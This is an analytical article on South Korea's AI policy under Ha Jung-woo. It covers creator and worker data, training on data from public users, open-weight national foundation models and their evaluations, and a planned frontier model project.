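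The plan includes concessions to creators. Developers would have to keep their training data and describe it in outline. The culture ministry was to send a copyright bill to parliament by September 2026, and the science ministry was to follow with its own bill by the end of the year. Both ministries must first secure "sufficient agreement" between AI companies and creators. Ha's August remarks fit the half of the scheme that relies on a market. He did not say whether he supports letting developers use everything else before paying for it, which would include most blog posts and amateur pictures.

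### What skilled workers know

In the same answer on 31 August, Ha discussed tacit knowledge, the know-how that skilled workers have never written down. Workers at small and medium-sized manufacturers outside the capital are aging, he said, and the government should help preserve what they know before they retire. Several ministries already run projects to record it, and he wants the council to connect them. Two days later, in the keynote that 최 covered, he contrasted this kind of industrial data with text anyone can get from the internet.

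This is a better argument for Korean data than the one based on language. Foreign companies can collect Korean web pages, and several have evidently collected enough for their models to answer well in Korean, but they cannot collect data on what happens inside a shipyard without the yard's cooperation.

Recording it is hard, though. A welder may slow down because the arc sounds wrong, without ever having put that rule into words. To teach it to a robot, someone would have to repeatedly film the work, log the machine's settings and match both to how the weld turned out. Under the action plan, the industry ministry is to build a "robot AI data factory" to gather such data in real and simulated plants. A platform to pool robot data from companies and universities is due to start in 2027.

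Manufacturers are reluctant to share data because they fear losing trade secrets. The plan offers them secure cloud spaces, tax credits, and extra points when they bid for government projects. A company that films its welders and hands over the recordings qualifies for these rewards, and the plan doesn't require it to pass any of them on to the welders. Ha proposed revenue sharing for creators, but for skilled workers he spoke only of preserving and using their knowledge. Welders have nothing comparable to a novelist's copyright to bargain with, which is a reason to consider their share before the recording starts.

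Ha wants Korea to sell the tokens that drive robots in shipyards and car plants around the world. But if those robots learned from Korean welders, foreign shipyards would be buying some of the skill that Korean yards now compete on.

### Learning from the users of AI for Everyone

Ha's newest source of data is people's use of the assistants and agents in AI for Everyone, the government program to give all residents access to Korean AI services. On 8 September 2026, he said that this data should go back into training the models. Better models would then attract more users, who would produce more data, as 안 reported. Eom described a similar loop in November for specialized models in fields such as law and manufacturing.

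The figures Eom presented show why the government wants this. In October, about 91 percent of AI app users in Korea used ChatGPT, which had 18.76 million monthly users there, up 43.8 percent from a year earlier. Korean developers see little of what Koreans ask AI for, and without more users they lack the data to improve their services much. Free access might bring in enough users to supply that data, if the service is good enough to keep them.

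But people tell assistants about their illnesses and debts, and an agent that handles errands may see their messages and bank accounts. The terms of consent matter more for a state program meant for everyone than for an ordinary app. Residents would need to know whether they can use the service without letting their conversations be used for training, and whether the company that runs it shares the data with other developers. Ha did not address either question in his September remarks.

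The government is also trying to loosen the law on personal data. Companies can use such data for research, including commercial research, once they replace or remove identifying details. According to the action plan, this is too restrictive for some purposes, because self-driving cars have to be trained on real faces and medical AI requires records that can be matched to the same patient across hospitals. The privacy commission was therefore to seek an amendment by the end of 2026 that would let developers train on unaltered personal data in a secure cloud after a review. Applicants would be able to check the progress and outcome of their case within 30 days.

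According to the plan, there is no clear test of whether training falls within the purpose people originally agreed to, and disputes over this will continue. AI for Everyone could easily become the subject of one. The amendment and its security guidelines were due by the end of 2026, but the commission has until the end of 2027 to produce its broader plan for preventing leaks from high-impact AI systems that learn from personal data.

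## Why he wants Korean models released openly, and what has come of it

Ha first made the case for openness shortly before he joined the government in June 2025, when he proposed that the state provide chips to companies like the one he worked for in exchange for open models. The Korea Times reported that the aim was to help a local ecosystem grow.

The bargain makes economic sense because training a large model is expensive, while copying its weights costs almost nothing. If the state pays for the chips and the firm keeps the model to itself, the public has subsidized one company's product. If the firm releases the weights, a hospital software start-up can build on the model without paying to train its own. The firm loses some of what it could have charged for access, but it can still sell hosting and support.

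### What Ha took from DeepSeek

On 5 February 2025, soon after DeepSeek's sudden success, Ha spoke at a meeting hosted by the ministry for small businesses. Then head of Naver Cloud's AI center, he said the government should pay for 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used to train AI) and urge firms to build open-source models. With joint public and private investment, he said, Korea could certainly match DeepSeek. According to Asia Business Daily's *Possible Korean DeepSeek with GPU Secured through Public-Private Investment*, he also warned that DeepSeek's reported cost of 8 billion won covered a single training run and left out earlier failures and researchers who cost about 2 billion won each. The chief technology officer of Upstage, which like Naver Cloud stood to receive the chips, wanted 15,000 GPUs for two years.

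Speaking at the National Assembly on 18 February, Ha predicted an open-source contest between the United States and China. He said open models would end up in robots, devices and data centers, and that whoever dominated that ecosystem would largely control the supply chain around it. He wanted Korea to strengthen its own open ecosystem so that it would not depend completely on either country's. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Emergence Sparks US-China Open Source Hegemony Competition* also reports that he said DeepSeek had disclosed so much that others could now enter the market without astronomical investment.

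That can be consistent with his warning about hidden costs 13 days earlier, because the first developer pays for the failed attempts and later ones can read about what worked. It also means the Korean alternative Ha had in mind would owe something to a Chinese company's openness.

### What Naver gave away

Naver had been selling HyperCLOVA X as a service. On 24 April 2025, while Ha still ran its AI innovation center, the company released three small models from the same family that anyone could download and use commercially for free. They have 3 billion, 1.5 billion and 0.5 billion weights, compared with 204 billion in the first HyperCLOVA. The largest can also process images and video. According to Naver's *HyperCLOVA X to be Released as Free Open Source for Commercial Use* (2025), earlier major Korean models had been open only for research.

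The flagship was not among them. Naver built a reasoning model on it, HyperCLOVA X THINK, and unveiled that model on 30 June. Three weeks later, when Ha had been in government for five weeks, Naver released a version with 14 billion weights. Engineers had removed the less important weights from the large model, then trained the smaller one to reproduce the large model's outputs. Naver reported that the three April models had passed a million downloads and that other developers had made about 50 models from them.

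The 50 derived models are better evidence for Ha's theory than the million downloads, because one user can download a model many times. The chief executive of Naver Cloud, the subsidiary that built the original models, said small models were among those most in demand, so the company did give away something people wanted. Still, it released models that a small business could run cheaply and held back its most capable one. Under Ha's bargain, the state would pay for the chips and receive the large models in return.

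### Five teams and a rule about origins

The science ministry briefed companies on the national foundation model project on 27 June 2025, 12 days after Ha became presidential secretary. According to Asia Business Daily's *Developers Calling for "Sovereign AI" Take the Helm*, the ministry planned to choose five teams, eliminate some at each evaluation, and release the resulting model as open source. This was close to what Ha had proposed, but the ministry ran the project and had probably designed much of it before he arrived.

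Fifteen groups applied, and in August the government chose Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI, a subsidiary of the game company NCSoft. According to *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 processors from SK Telecom and Naver and divided them among the other three teams. All five teams also received training data and an offer of about $1.4 million each to recruit researchers from abroad, which only Upstage accepted. In return, they had to release every technical component of their models. The project's total budget was about $350 million, and the first round provided less than a third of the chips Ha had asked for.

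The first evaluation, in early 2026, led to a dispute over what counted as a Korean model. Benchmarks made up 40 percent of the score, expert reviews 35 percent and user tests 25 percent. NC AI came last and was eliminated. The government then disqualified Naver because its model used vision and audio encoders from Alibaba's Qwen family. An encoder is a separate network that turns a picture or a sound into numbers a language model can work with. The government decided that teams could copy a foreign design but had to train every part from scratch, even the auxiliary ones. It set this rule only after the teams had submitted their models. Naver replied that it had its own encoders and could swap them in at any time, but the government refused to readmit it.

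Naver built on a released component of Qwen, as Ha hopes other companies will do with Korean models. This posed little security risk, since Alibaba cannot switch off weights that Naver has already downloaded. The rule makes more sense as a test of skill than as a security measure. A company that has never trained an encoder must wait for someone else to release a better one, and the project was meant to teach Korean firms to train their own. It would have been fairer to tell the teams about the rule beforehand.

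Some start-ups had feared that Ha and Bae, the science minister, would favor companies they had worked for. While Ha was presidential secretary, his former employer, Naver, lost its place, though Bae's old laboratory at LG remained.

### Four open models, and the loss of Motif

The government had planned for four teams but was one short after two left, so it held an extra contest. The winner was Motif Technologies, a company of fewer than 30 people that had raised $17 million. By 4 August 2026, all four teams had posted models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, as 이 (2026) reported in *개방형 국산 AI 출격…국가대표 4사4색 전략은*. The government announced the results of the second evaluation two weeks later.

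| Team | Model | Weights (billions) | Result, 18 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 | Through |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 688 | Through |
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 (preview) | 314 | Out |
| Upstage | Solar Open 2 | 250 | Through |

LG and SK Telecom chose the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone modify a model and use it commercially. Motif promised similar freedom for its final version. Ha's bargain worked in this respect, since a Korean start-up can build a business on LG's model, which is more than 50 times the size of the largest one Naver gave away in 2025.

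The evaluation went less well. Motif 3 scored 10 points higher than Upstage's model on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Kan and colleagues called it the best open model from outside China and put the computing cost at about $15 million, including experiments. It came first on the project's benchmarks but last with both the experts and the users. The users knew whose model they were testing, which may have helped the better-known companies. The ten experts graded matters such as "future plans" and "ecosystem impact", where a conglomerate has an obvious advantage. There is a case for those criteria, because a model helps other companies only if its maker can keep supporting and improving it, and a company of 30 might struggle to. But under them Motif got little credit for building the strongest model with the fewest people.

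Kan and colleagues also heard that reviewers worried about foreign investors taking Motif's technology abroad. Anyone can download Motif's model, so this worry makes sense only if the valuable part is the team and its knowledge of how to train the next model, which releasing weights does not share. Because Motif lost its government support, it may now have to leave Korea to find money and chips.

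Ha was out of office when this happened. When reporters asked him about it on 31 August, his first day as vice chairman, he declined to say whether any company had done well or badly. He told 최 and 안 that the council should ask whether a knockout competition was still the right method. A week later, ZDNet Korea's *국가AI전략위, 독파모 3차 평가 참여하나* (2026) reported that he thought the ministry had made mistakes by running the evaluation almost alone. He planned to ask the ministry to let the council check the next evaluation, which will reduce the field from three companies (LG, SK Telecom and Upstage) to two in February 2027.

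### Why not use someone else's open model?

American models perform better and Chinese open-weight models are cheap, so critics ask why Korea should build its own. 이승현 (2026) treats this question as central to the criticism in *독파모와 프런티어 AI를 계속 가져가야 하는 다섯 가지 이유*, a column that supports the Korean projects.

Ha replied at the same press conference with his security argument. He said the strongest models may not be released, or governments may restrict them, as Washington did in June, and unequal access would then spread to almost every industry.

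There are some signs that he is right about the supply. Lee Jin-soo, an AI policy official at the science ministry, said on 28 October that even China, which has promoted open weights, was moving toward export controls on its top models (조, 2026, *과기정통부 "AI 인프라·모델·활용 경쟁력 강화로 3강 도약"*). Licenses are tightening too. Kan and colleagues note that a business earning more than $20 million a year from hosting models needs a separate agreement to offer Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

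Even so, a cutoff would affect only future models. A Korean bank already running a downloaded Chinese model would have no reason to switch until a Korean one became better. In the meantime, Korea needs people who can train a competitive model if the releases stop. Maintaining that ability as insurance is cheap at Motif's level, but not at the frontier level Ha wants.

### His October proposals

At an industry event in Seoul on 6 October 2026, an engineer from a large Korean company asked Ha how the national project's models could compete with foreign ones that improve so quickly. Ha made several suggestions, which he called personal and not settled government policy (ZDNet Korea, *하정우 부위원장 "독파모, 시험 점수 넘어 실제 선택받는 모델 돼야"*, 2026).

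He proposed judging models partly by how often developers around the world choose them for agents and services, because benchmark scores alone don't show whether a model can compete. This is a good idea, but developers also choose models for their price and documentation, and a count of downloads would be easy to inflate. A global count could also undervalue a model that is excellent in Korean but ordinary in English. Still, this measure would test openness directly, since the point of releasing a model is for others to use it.

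Ha next suggested that developers distil very large models into smaller ones for particular purposes, because a company may find a very large model too expensive to run on its own servers. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one, much as Naver's 14-billion-weight model did. Ha argued that Korea needs a strong large model first, because the small one's quality depends on it. He also wants teams to supply a good "harness", the software that connects a model to applications and helps it perform well in real work.

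Finally, he wanted evaluators to consider safety. He said that models that write code well can help attackers, so evaluators should check how reliably a model behaves and whether it can help defend against cyberattacks.

### Who uses the Korean models

Korea's best model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 63 for the best American model and 60 for the best Chinese one, according to figures that Eom Yeol of the science ministry presented in November 2026 (안 covered the talk). That puts Korea third, 13 points behind China. Kan and colleagues say a 10-point gap on the index has almost always meant a step change in ability. In their comparison of 1 September, Motif's model scored highest among the Korean ones. If Motif's model still led in November, Korea's score came from the team the government had dropped.

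The gap in use is wider still. ChatGPT dominates among Korean users, and Anthropic's Claude, the second most popular app in October, had grown from 140,000 monthly users to 2.1 million. These figures reflect the use of chatbots more than of open models, which ordinary users seldom download. Bae gave more relevant evidence on 30 September, when he admitted on Facebook that many Korean workplaces still used Chinese open-weight models. He wrote that the project's next goal should be AI that people in the field choose.

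People in industry and academia want the state to help by buying Korean AI, as 김 (2026) reported in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*. AI for Everyone already does something like this. For 2027, the government proposed 250 billion won for it, enough to serve up to 10 million people a day with Korean models, according to 서 (2026) in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. Such purchases would give developers income and feedback, but they would not show that anyone preferred the models, which is what Ha proposed to measure.

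### Will the frontier model be open?

The government's main response to the gap is a separate frontier project. 서 reported that Bae told parliament he had proposed it himself. The plan called for the state to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), ten times the budget of the national foundation model project, and for private investors to add a matching share. Most of the state's money would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation processors. At a briefing on 2 October, Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said it would be unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies, but that Korea could aim to come close to China's top open models (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*).

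The older project already aims for at least 95 percent of the performance of the latest global models, so the two overlap. On 6 October, Han Jun-ho, a ruling-party lawmaker, warned against paying twice for GPUs to do the same development work. Bae replied that the projects were separate, though one would feed into the other, according to *한준호 의원 "독파모·프론티어 AI, GPU·예산 중복 투입 막아야"* (한, 2026).

The ministry had considered giving the frontier work to the older project's two finalists. Bae said the ministry dropped that idea because raising a company's allotment from about 1,000 GPUs to more than 10,000 would look like favoritism. Under the new plan, other companies, including start-ups, can apply, which could give a team like Motif another chance. The plan also makes duplication more likely, because the finalists will keep their support whether or not they win the new contract.

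The final sum may be smaller than planned. The money was to come from a new Future Response Fund (이데일리, *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자*, 2026). When parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December, it cut the fund's planned spending by 6.4 trillion won (박, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*, 2026).

Officials have not publicly required the winner to release its model. Ryu did not mention such a requirement at the October briefing, where he said the selection rules were still undecided. The financing makes one harder to impose. The older project gave companies grants, so the state could ask for open models in return. For the frontier project, 서 reported, the ministry switched to equity. The state and the private investors would then own shares in a company whose most valuable product might be the model, and giving it away could cost them money. Governments also do not usually publish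 strategic assets, and Bae calls frontier AI a "national strategic asset".

Releasing models openly also carries a security risk. A company that runs a closed model can block an attacker or repair a faulty safeguard. Once it releases the weights, it can't recall the copies, and anyone who has one can try to train the safeguards away. Ha did not address this risk in his reported remarks of 31 August, 8 September or 6 October 2026. Yet he argues that export controls will spread because the best models have become powerful hacking tools. A Korean model that caught up with those models would be just as useful to hackers, and they could get a copy once it was released. His proposal to judge models on safety could help, but only if the evaluators test a model before its release and can block that release.
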